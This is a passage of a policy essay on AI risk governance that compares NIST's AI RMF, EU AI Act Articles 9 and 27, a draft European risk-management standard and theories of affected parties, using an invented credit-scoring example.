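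Laux and colleagues searched two research databases for work on trust and AI in the public sector. They found 541 papers and kept 71, of which 38 mainly argued about what ought to happen and 33 mainly studied what does happen. They focused on 22 that treated citizens' trust in public institutions as an outcome. The results were mixed. People in one experiment gave more weight to forecasts from algorithms than to forecasts from human experts, while Americans in another trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. It is therefore hard to predict whether the Act will raise or lower trust, and harder still for a private lender, whose customers can sometimes go elsewhere.

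The final Act still requires acceptable residual risk, but legislators could answer that they promised trustworthy systems, not that people would trust them. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that the enacted law sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. That answer somewhat weakens the charge of confusion, but it leaves a gap in the Commission's plan because people who don't trust the systems may still decline to use them.

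*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* defends the risk-based approach more directly. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, just as they cannot inspect the wiring of a kettle. The CE marking, which indicates that a product conforms to EU law, serves as a proxy for trustworthiness, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. On this view, the marking gives people a reason to rely on a system beyond the hope that it works.

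This seems right but incomplete, and it is compatible with O'Neill's point that people who cannot assess the evidence themselves have to trust the mechanisms that hold developers to account. But those mechanisms then have to deserve trust. The 2021 proposal let outside assessors, called notified bodies, charge fees and apparently let providers choose among them, so Laux and colleagues feared that assessors would be lenient with clients to win repeat business. For many high-risk systems, providers could do the assessment themselves instead.

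### Reasonable distrust of a compliant system

An applicant's trust may depend less on the assessor than on her past dealings with the lender. Solaiman (2025) reports in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* that critics say the Act's focus on risk neglects the relationships on which patients' trust depends. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue more generally that a system cannot become trustworthy by complying with standards. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build up or withdraw over time. On this view, people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may rationally distrust an AI system that complies with every principle, and their distrust is a legitimate response to injustice.

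Suppose the lender spent twenty years turning down almost everyone from one part of the city. It now buys a new scoring system, and an auditor confirms that error rates there are the same as elsewhere. A resident who still stays away may be acting rationally. She has twenty years of evidence about the lender, but her only evidence about the software is a report that the lender probably paid for. She cannot check the report, and she will be harmed if it is wrong. The philosopher Naomi Scheman, whom Laux and colleagues quote, calls this "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Baier described trust as easily wounded and "not at all easily healed".

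The resident's distrust can be reasonable and still mistaken. If the new system is fair, her distrust may keep her from getting a loan she would have been offered. Her history with the lender doesn't prove that the system is bad, but it does mean that a good audit need not change her mind. Adding an eighth or ninth characteristic to the list probably wouldn't change it either, because she is worried about the lender's past conduct.

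Amugongo and colleagues propose long-term collaboration instead, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity". Design publicity means that developers explain why they built a system as they did and what values it reflects, along with the technical details. Under this principle, the lender would have to publish its reasons for a cutoff of 600, including how bad it considers a wrongful refusal compared with a default.

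Their example is a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would agree on its goals, choose the data together and define success, for instance as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After launch, a committee representing all of them would review its performance, and developers could restore an earlier version if an update made it less accurate.

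The example shows what the process would involve but provides no evidence that the process would win back lost trust. It is also unclear who would speak for a community whose members disagree. Amugongo and colleagues want both collective and individual consent, but a majority could accept a system that some members have good reason to fear. Close relationships can also protect bad behaviour. Baier observed that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust too.

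People whom an institution has wronged may need lists more than anyone else. The resident has no good relationship with the lender to rely on, and a general assurance of respect would help her little. If the lender has to publish its error rates for each neighbourhood, a journalist or campaign group can test the figures and expose false ones. Amugongo and colleagues consider it infeasible to replace such tools and want developers to use them with more attention to local relationships. Their own four principles are also a short list.

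### How researchers study trustworthiness

A checkable claim helps the resident only if somebody checks it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They found that even specialists in AI ethics often leave out this check.

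They began with 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", removed six extended abstracts and screened the other 235. They kept 43 that helped explain a system's trustworthiness and treated it as a measure, a result or a main theme of discussion. They left out literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers. Their agreement was initially 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences and recoded.

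Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. Five of the other nine used surveys. Many studies also did not clearly distinguish trust from trustworthiness. For example, they measured how often people agreed with an AI system's answers, but a persuasive system that is often wrong would score well on that measure.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the research tends to favour technical precision over social and ethical considerations. Their counts complicate this a little, because the papers don't seem to focus mainly on classic engineering concerns. When they compared the papers with ISO/IEC's examples of trustworthiness characteristics, they found transparency in 21 papers and accountability and explainability in 12 each, but robustness and security in only four each and safety in three.

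The conclusion is more convincing if "technical" means treating trustworthiness as a set of system attributes. Twelve papers looked at the institutions that develop AI, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that the literature seldom examined who sets the criteria for trustworthiness or whose harms count. Their search may exaggerate this gap, because it would have missed a study of how residents resisted police software unless the study used the word "trustworthiness". They also note that both conferences have drawn mostly on Western institutions, and suggest extending the review to the large technical conferences for comparison.

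Researchers who measured every characteristic on a list would still have to combine the results. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given level of accuracy or explainability adds. They want developers to justify the characteristics they choose and the weight they give each, and to acknowledge the perspective they are judging from.

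## Who decides the trade-offs and how much risk is acceptable?

Under most frameworks, the organisation that builds or uses the system chooses the weights that Mehrotra and colleagues want developers to justify. The frameworks differ mainly in how much they restrict this choice.

### Context and risk tolerance in NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides Govern, Map, Measure and Manage into numbered outcomes that an organisation should reach. Context of use enters mainly through Map, where most organisations start once they have policies in place. Three of its outcomes matter most here:

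- Map 1.1: the organisation documents the system's purposes, settings and users, the laws and norms that apply, and the possible benefits and harms to individuals, communities and society.
- Map 1.4: it defines the system's business value.
- Map 1.5: it determines and documents its risk tolerance.

Under Map 1.1, the lender might write that many applicants need money within days and that a wrongful refusal may push them towards a more expensive lender. Under Map 1.4, it might record the salaries it will save by deciding faster. Under Map 1.5, it might set a limit, such as refusing no more than 8% of the applicants who would have repaid. NIST provides no rule for deriving that limit from what the lender wrote under Map 1.1, so the lender could describe every harm to applicants accurately and still set the limit at 20%.

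That limit then affects much of the remaining work. Under Govern 1.3, the organisation's risk tolerance determines how much risk management it needs to do. Under Measure 2.6, it has to show that the system is safe and that the residual risk is within the tolerance. Under Measure 1.3, it is to consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A lender with a high tolerance can therefore test less, meet Measure 2.6 more easily and find less reason to consult applicants, the people most likely to object to it.

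The law sets some limits, and under Govern 1.1 organisations should understand and manage their legal duties. NIST also expects organisations to decide after the Map function whether to go ahead at all, so a lender could decide not to use a scoring system. But organisations may choose which outcomes to apply, so a lender could define the business value carefully while skipping half of Map 1.1.

### What measurement leaves open

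Two characteristics can conflict, as predictive accuracy and interpretability do in one of NIST's examples. Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST accepts that what to do about it depends on "the values at play in the relevant context".

The lender could face this conflict when choosing between two models. The first is a scorecard that adds up points for a dozen facts, so the lender can tell each refused applicant exactly why they fell short. The second combines hundreds of variables and predicts better, but the lender can give only an approximate reason. These are invented results for 10,000 applicants:

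| | Scorecard | Complex model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 520 | 400 |
| Of these, reversed after the applicant disputes the reason | 60 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 460 | 390 |
| Approved, but default | 330 | 300 |

Applicants catch more mistakes with the scorecard because they know what to dispute. This narrows the gap, but the scorecard still produces 70 more lasting wrongful refusals and 30 more defaults. In return, everyone the lender refuses gets an accurate reason.

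More testing could improve these figures. It might also find a simple model that predicts as well as the complex one, which would remove the trade-off. But no test can determine whether accurate reasons for everyone are worth 70 wrongful refusals. A refused applicant who plans to reapply next year might think they are. The 70 people presumably would not, and the lender cannot ask them because it does not know who they are. Conflicts between fairness metrics raise the same problem.

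"The values at play" could mean the lender's values, the applicants' or wider society's. NIST wants organisations to resolve trade-offs in a transparent and "appropriately justifiable" way, but does not specify to whom. The 30 avoided defaults might justify the complex model to shareholders, but a refused applicant would want a different argument. NIST also wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system, though the lender can listen to all of them and still decide as it likes.

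### Who decides inside the lender

Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. NIST also expects an organisation's governing authorities to set its values and risk tolerance, and managers to align the technical work with them. On paper, the lender's board therefore sets its risk tolerance, and its executives are responsible for the choice between the two models.

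In practice, a more junior employee may make the choice. A data scientist compares several models by accuracy and so rejects the scorecard before any executive hears of it. A product manager then writes a business case that compares the complex model with the old manual process. The executives approve it without learning that they could have had accurate explanations by accepting somewhat less accurate predictions. Nobody has concealed anything, and the data scientist may not have seen the choice of measure as a value judgement.

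NIST's framework offers some protection against this. It calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, documented metrics, and regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. These steps would help most if the lender also recorded which models it rejected and why.

A lender that buys its system has less control than one that builds its own. The software company chose the type of model before the lender saw it, so the lender's executives may be responsible for a trade-off that they can only accept or refuse as a whole.

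### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this was unworkable, because a provider can always add another safeguard and needs to know when it may stop.

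Their evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law already used the phrase. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, had treated the phrase much like "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets manufacturers consider costs. The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then clarified that manufacturers could not consider costs in Europe. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

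The strict rule thus seems to have hidden some cost calculations without ending them. This evidence is mostly reactions from industry, which had its own reasons to dislike the rule, and it does not show whether devices became safer.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test like the one in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of a precaution and its effect on the activity's usefulness. They give the example of a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would reduce accidents but make driving nearly pointless. They also suggest "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise. This standard generally requires a provider to adopt a safeguard unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

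These rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software company could add three safeguards and values preventing each wrongful refusal at €2,000. Suppose also that a safeguard's cost is "grossly disproportionate" if it is more than ten times the benefit.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Refusals prevented | Benefit | As far as possible | Simple cost-benefit test | As low as reasonably practicable |
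| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better income data | €50,000 | 100 | €200,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| A second model that checks refusals | €300,000 | 20 | €40,000 | Required | Not required | Required |
| A separate model for every town | €2,000,000 | 2 | €4,000 | Required | Not required | Not required |

If the company valued the harm of a wrongful refusal at €20,000, perhaps because some applicants lose a job when they cannot buy a car, the second safeguard would be worth €400,000 and also pass the simple test. The €2,000 and the factor of ten are judgements, not facts about the system. A reasonableness test makes such judgements explicit, but someone still has to decide them.

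Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that this objection is serious, especially since commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They answer that "as far as possible" also involves a hidden judgement. In practice, providers would stop at the "state of the art", which seems to mean roughly good industry practice, and large technology companies do much to shape that practice. They cite Google, which announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, for fear of losing out to OpenAI.

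### What Article 9 requires

The final rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, combines parts of the competing drafts. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament. The Council, which represents the member states, limited the article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

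The Parliament's version would have required the risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, involved experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and had providers weigh risk measures against the system's benefits. The legislators kept some of the wording that eases the burden on providers but dropped the wording that would have involved outsiders in the judgement.

The final text also leaves room for disagreement about costs. A safeguard can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive, so on a strict reading the software company might have to build a separate model for every town. On a more lenient reading, the article does not cover a risk that only a €2 million safeguard could reduce, because the company could not "reasonably" mitigate it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be practicable only if read together with other provisions on reasonableness,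 and the legislators kept only some of those provisions. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also discusses a need for further guidance.

Under the lenient reading, the article does not cover a serious risk that no reasonable design change would reduce, so nobody has to judge whether that particular risk is acceptable. The legislators probably did not intend this, and the requirement to judge the overall residual risk may prevent it.

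Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This stops a company from finding that its system wrongly refuses 12% of good applicants and only then deciding that 12% is acceptable. But the company could still choose 12% beforehand, because the article sets no thresholds and does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable.

### A draft standard that sets no level

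CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is a draft European standard meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 9. It leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires them to set objective risk acceptability criteria for deciding whether a residual risk is low enough to go ahead, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The process runs roughly like this:

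1. The provider's management sets a policy for establishing the criteria.
2. The provider sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
3. It identifies hazards, both in the system's intended use and in misuse that it can reasonably foresee, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
4. It evaluates the risks, then reduces them in a set order of preference for different kinds of safeguard.
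5. It evaluates what remains, first risk by risk and then overall.
6. It reviews the process before sale and keeps collecting information afterwards.

"Objective" here presumably means that an assessor can check whether the system meets the criterion. A provider could limit the share of good applicants it wrongly refuses to 5% or to 20%, and either limit would be objective in that sense. The draft's guidance on establishing the criteria, about four pages long, may rule out the laxest limits, but the provider still chooses the number.

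The draft improves on a general notion of risk tolerance in one respect, which is that it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than risks to the organisations themselves. A software company following it could not list a lender's losses from defaults as a risk and treat applicants' losses as secondary.

Providers must also take the state of the art into account, which the draft describes as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". This largely confirms what Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspected about the term. If most companies that sell credit scores tolerate a 10% rate of wrongful refusals, a provider could cite that as accepted practice, even though applicants had no part in accepting it.

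One annex covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interferences with them. A shorter annex covers objective evidence for those criteria. The main clauses require providers to manage risks to rights, but both annexes are "informative", so providers can comply without following the specific advice on when an interference might be acceptable. People also disagree about whether anyone should treat a right as a risk to be kept within limits.

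The standard is not finished. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the drafters completed their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. National standards bodies began the enquiry, a round of comments and voting, in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* listed its closing date as the end of July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the high-risk requirements begin for uses such as credit scoring.

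That date could slip. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard from this programme, on quality management. Its draft had failed the enquiry vote at the start of the year, after receiving 1,288 comments.

Speeding up the standards process can also leave objections unresolved. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, and leave any comments for the next version. If they use it for this draft, national bodies could approve the draft while objecting that it sets no risk levels, and the first version would be published unchanged.

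If the Commission then accepts the standard, providers that follow it will have the presumption of conformity. A regulator who thinks 20% is far too high would apparently have to show why the provider's criteria fall short of the law even though the provider set them by the approved process.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models make a similar judgement about much larger harms. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the chapter's fourth commitment, each provider that signs up to it defines its own criteria for accepting these risks. The criteria include measurable tiers of risk, and the provider must apply them with a safety margin. It should go ahead with a model only if it judges the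 risks acceptable.

The provider must explain and justify its criteria in a document it gives to the Commission's AI Office. A regulator therefore sees the reasoning, which NIST's framework does not guarantee, but the provider still sets the first limit.

The code also covers who decides inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate, which are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Dividing these responsibilities among different people should make it harder for the team that wants to release a model to be the only judge of the model's risks. However, all of these people may work for a company that loses revenue when it delays a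 release.

Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Is discretion justified?

The practical argument for discretion is that a single limit would suit few uses. Wrongly refusing 5% of good applicants may be tolerable for holiday loans, but that rate may be far too high for emergency rent loans. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, points out that precise standards are hard to write for a technology as new and complex as AI, and for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract, so providers and deployers have to do part of the assessment themselves. A lender may know that many of its applicants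 are seasonal workers whose income looks unstable every winter, which an official writing a rule for all of Europe could easily miss.

But this argument is a stronger case for giving discretion to the lender than to the software company. Article 9 places the judgement at the design stage and requires providers to consider the "presumable context" of use. A company that sells one system to forty lenders has to make many assumptions about how each will use it. Knowing the local facts also doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

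The main objection is that the party that profits sets the limit. The two cutoffs from the earlier example show how this can change a decision without any bad faith. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender €300 in lost profit and a default costs it €3,000. The lower cutoff, with 400 wrongful refusals and 300 defaults, then costs the lender €1.02 million. The higher cutoff, with 700 wrongful refusals and 150 defaults, costs it €660,000, so it chooses the higher one. Adding a loss of €2,000 for each wrongly refused applicant, but leaving aside the harm a default does to the borrower, raises the totals to €1.82 million for the lower cutoff and €2.06 million for the higher one, which makes the lower cutoff better. The lender could openly document its choice of the higher cutoff and stay within its stated tolerance, and 300 more people would go without loans they would have repaid.

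Competition only weakly discourages lenders here from turning away good customers. A lender that does so loses them to its rivals, but refused applicants rarely learn that they would have been good customers, and the rivals may be using the same software.

Before the Act passed, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that it "effectively delegates political decisions" to the European standards organisations. The draft standard in turn leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the provider. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called in November for greater openness about how the standards organisations work. That openness might explain why the drafters left out risk levels, but it would not set any.

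Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators with political legitimacy to guide these judgements, with input from the people affected. They suggest that the Commission could issue its own specifications if the standards fall short on fundamental rights. Regulators could, for instance, set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for common kinds of loan. They would first have to agree on how to estimate that rate, and then defend the limit to lenders who think it too strict and applicants who think it too lax.

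## Who counts as an affected party, and who identifies them?

A regulator or lender that wants input from the people a lending system affects first needs to know who they are. In practice, the lender often draws up the list. Applicants are an obvious entry, but guarantors, who have promised to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't, are easier to forget. People who never apply because they expect a refusal do not appear in the lender's records.

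Even a deliberate attempt to list every affected party can miss some. *ECHO* (2025), which presents a method for anticipating the harms of AI systems, lists the stakeholders for a bank's system: the bank and its employees, other banks, the developers, the applicants, their families and friends, and society. Applicants who are women or belong to ethnic minorities have separate entries. The list does not mention guarantors, and it includes people who never apply only under "society", which gives the bank no particular reason to look for them.

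### AI actors and affected communities in NIST's framework

NIST often refers to "AI actors". As the OECD defines the term, it includes the lender and its loan officers but not a refused applicant, because she plays no active role. She belongs to what NIST calls "affected communities" or "impacted communities", which live with the results of a system that others build and run.

The label matters because it determines how much contact the lender should have with her. Under Map 5.2, NIST expects an organisation to have staff and practices for regular engagement with "relevant AI actors". Under Govern 5.2, the team regularly incorporates "adjudicated feedback" from these actors into the system, after someone decides which feedback to accept. If applicants are not AI actors, the lender can achieve both outcomes by talking to the software company and its own loan officers. But a lender could defend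 either including or excluding applicants, because NIST's wording is inconsistent. Measure 1.3 lists affected communities separately from AI actors, while Measure 4.3 and Manage 4.3 refer to relevant AI actors "including affected communities".

Under Govern 5.1, organisations collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. The lender's marketing department is outside that team, so its views would technically count. Map 5.1 lists outside feedback as one possible source for estimating a system's effects, along with incident reports and experience with similar systems.

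The framework provides more firmly for applicants after launch. Measure 3.3 calls for a way for end users and impacted communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, though people who never applied have no outcome to appeal. Manage 4.3 calls for the organisation to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. Unlike the consultation in Measure 1.3, neither provision depends on the organisation's risk tolerance.

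NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, adds some detail to Measure 1.3. It recommends "participatory approaches" for assessing the effects of changes such as retiring a model, and suggests that organisations document how far affected parties can test the system and give feedback. It also recommends testing prototypes early with end users. In lending, these are mostly loan officers, so a lender could follow that advice without involving any applicants.

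### Who must make an assessment under Article 27

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written assessment, before they use a system, of how that use could affect people's basic rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty falls on:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use AI for most of the high-risk purposes on the Act's list (critical infrastructure is an exception)
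- any deployer, public or private, that uses high-risk AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance

The lender therefore has to make an assessment even though it is a private company. A private employer that uses AI to screen job candidates generally does not have to, although a rejected candidate may lose more than a rejected borrower.

The lender must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also name "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in its specific context. It then sets out the risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a rival lender does not count. Guarantors and applicants' children can count, but the lender judges whether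 the system is "likely" to affect them.

A deployer does not have to consult the groups its system affects. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", particularly in the public sector. In a legal analysis, Mantelero (2024) recounts that the European Parliament wanted more participation, but the final AI Act dropped those elements. He also notes that the Act leaves open how a deployer should identify the affected groups and who may speak for them.

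Afterwards, the lender sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, on a template from the EU's AI Office. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or check the list of groups. The public may never see the assessment either. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which supports civil society groups, points out in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that public bodies must publish a summary in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not.

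Some lenders may not have to do an assessment for years. The duty presumably begins when the other high-risk requirements do, so a lender whose scoring system is exempt from those would apparently be exempt from the assessment too.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states' authorities can demand closer scrutiny before a system goes into use. That analysis concerns public-sector deployers, and it is less clear how far it applies to a private lender.

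### What the guide and the ISO standard add

ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a fuller method in December 2025, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025). Michele Loi, who had questioned the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, helped to write its questionnaire. The guide is mainly for public authorities, but a lender could use it too. The method has five phases:

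1. Plan the assessment, including whom to consult and with what resources.
2. Identify risks to rights through scenarios, judge their severity and likelihood, and choose measures to reduce them.
3. Decide whether to deploy the system, and publish a summary.
4. Monitor the results and update the assessment.
5. Consult affected people or their representatives, experts and civil society. Despite its number, this phase runs through all the others.

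The difference from Article 27 is largest at the third step, because a deployer following the guide has to consider not using the system. ECNL regards an assessment as weak if it reads like a justification for a decision already made, or if the people consulted had no influence on it. Its example is a system for detecting welfare fraud. Migrant organisations could explain that mismatched documents or informal housing might make honest claimants look suspicious. The lender's staff might also overlook informal housing, and a missing address history could similarly lower a score.

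ISO's *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) guides organisations of any kind in assessing how their AI systems affect individuals and societies. The standard does not require certification. Its section on interested parties separates "directly affected" parties from "other relevant" ones. The law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, describes a good assessment as one that consults people affected directly and indirectly, including vulnerable groups.

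The final draft, from January 2025, defines an interested party about as broadly as ISO/IEC's 2020 report defines a stakeholder, so a guarantor who believes the system affects her could identify herself as one. But the draft's examples of whom to contact for the assessment are research and development, marketing and sales, security and operations, legal staff and labour representatives, followed by "other relevant interested parties". An organisation may also assess only the systems it considers high-risk, provided it documents what it means by "high-risk".

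### The circularity in the all-affected principle

Democratic theorists have a more demanding rule, the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle includes more people than a rule limited to those a decision binds. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gives the example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones. Similarly, a loan contract binds the borrower and the guarantor, but a lender's refusal can affect a child who has signed nothing.

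It is hard to know whom to include before a decision is made. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the usual version of the principle, which includes everyone a decision actually affects, is incoherent. Who is actually affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group.

Suppose the lender is reconsidering its cutoff score of 600. Lowering it to 580 would change the outcome for the 1,000 applicants who score between 580 and 599. Raising it to 620 would change the outcome for the 900 who score between 600 and 619. Keeping it at 600 would change nobody's outcome. The lender cannot tell which of these people to invite to the discussion until it knows which cutoff it will choose, and the people it invites may change that choice.

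The options considered also depend on who is on the list of affected parties. The lender refuses an applicant with a score of 450 under all three cutoffs, so it might reasonably leave her off. But she might have proposed that a loan officer review every refusal, which would affect her and everyone else below the cutoff. The 1,900 people near the cutoff have less reason to suggest it.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Since a group could decide almost anything, this would include nearly everyone in every decision. The lender, for example, would have to hear from anyone who might ever want to borrow. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of determining who belongs in a decision and who does not.

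The circularity is less serious for a consultation than for an election, where the votes of excluded people are missing from the result. A lender that forgets guarantors can ask the people on its first list who is missing and which options it has overlooked, then consult again. This works best before the lender signs a contract with the software company, so ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* has engagement start when an organisation first considers a system. But the lender still decides who is on the first list, and those people may not know whom else to name.

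*Defining the demos* would limit what a group may do to others instead of giving everyone affected a vote. Individuals are free to run their own lives as long as they do not injure others, and groups could face similar restrictions. A legal maximum for wrongful refusals would be one such restriction, and it would protect an applicant nobody had thought to consult. But someone would still have to decide which injuries to cover, and a limit on wrongful refusals would not protect guarantors or people who never apply.

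### Ranking stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency

Managers have a practical reason to avoid long lists, since they cannot give everybody equal attention. In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of which stakeholders managers attend to. It uses three attributes:

- **Power:** the stakeholder can get the company to do something it would not otherwise do.
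- **Legitimacy:** people generally regard the claim as proper.
- **Urgency:** the claim is important to the stakeholder and cannot wait.

Managers give more attention to stakeholders who they think have more of these attributes. A financial regulator that opens an investigation into the lender has all three. A refused applicant who needs money for rent has a legitimate and urgent claim but almost no power. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call such stakeholders "dependent" because they need someone more powerful to act for them. Their example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which residents and wildlife in Alaska depended on the state government and the courts.

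The theory mainly describes how managers behave, and does so rather well. It would be a poor rule for deciding whom to consult about harm, because people without power are often those a company can harm with the fewest consequences for itself. The theory also relies on managers' perceptions. If nobody at the lender has thought about guarantors, they rank at the bottom, however much they stand to lose.

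Stakes would be a better basis than power for ranking affected parties. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects her interests compared with other people's. An applicant who may lose her home would then count for more than a shareholder who may lose ten euros of dividends. A ranking by power would probably favour shareholders. Angell and Huseby also discuss giving everyone an equal amount of voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A guarantor could then use most of hers on lending rules.

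*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) similarly favors identifying stakeholders in AI supply chains as those "having something at risk". This shortens the list, but the lender still has to decide which claims are reasonable, and people disagree about that.

### Whom each rule would reach in the lending example

Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would include every group in the table below. The other rules differ more.

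| Group | NIST | Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 | Ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants awaiting a decision | Consulted if the lender's risk tolerance calls for it | Lender must name them | Directly affected | Legitimate and urgent, with a little power as customers |
| Refused applicants | As above, and they can appeal | Lender must name them | Directly affected | Legitimate and often urgent, but with little power |
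| People who never apply | Only if the lender sees them as an affected community | Only if the lender thinks an effect on them likely | Probably "other relevant" parties | No power, and no claim that managers notice |
| Guarantors | As for people who never apply | Lender should name them, if it thinks of them | Probably directly affected | Legitimate, with some power before signing and urgent claims after a default |
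| Neighbourhoods | Covered as communities | Covered as groups, if an effect is likely | Probably "other relevant" parties | Legitimate, but powerful only when organised |

Identifying more affected parties can change the lender's decision. Refused applicants are harmed when the lender wrongly refuses someone, so they will tend to favour a lower cutoff. Guarantors are harmed when the lender approves someone who defaults. In the earlier example, the lower cutoff produced 300 defaults and the higher one 150. If a third of the defaulted loans had a guarantor, the lower cutoff would leave about 50 more guarantors owing someone else's debt. Refused applicants have a good argument for the lower cutoff, but a lender that consulted only them would miss a good argument against it.

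People who never apply are the hardest group to identify. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents who want a loan and would repay it. In the first, 800 apply and the lender wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 40. In the second, where the lender has a bad reputation, 400 apply and it wrongly refuses 5%, or 20. The second district has the same error rate and fewer wrongful refusals, but 620 of its residents go without a loan they would have repaid (600 who never applied and 20 whom the lender refused), compared with 240 in the first.

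Mantelero's method measures exposure to a risk against the potentially affected group instead of the whole population. This is sensible, because the risk to borrowers would look tiny as a share of everyone in the country, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the group is defined. In the second district, the problem affects 5% of the group if the lender counts only applicants, and 62% if it counts everyone who wanted a loan and would have repaid it. The scoring system did not cause all of the 62%, since some people stay away because of what the lender did before it bought the software. But with the wider definition, the lender would at least see that there was something to investigate.

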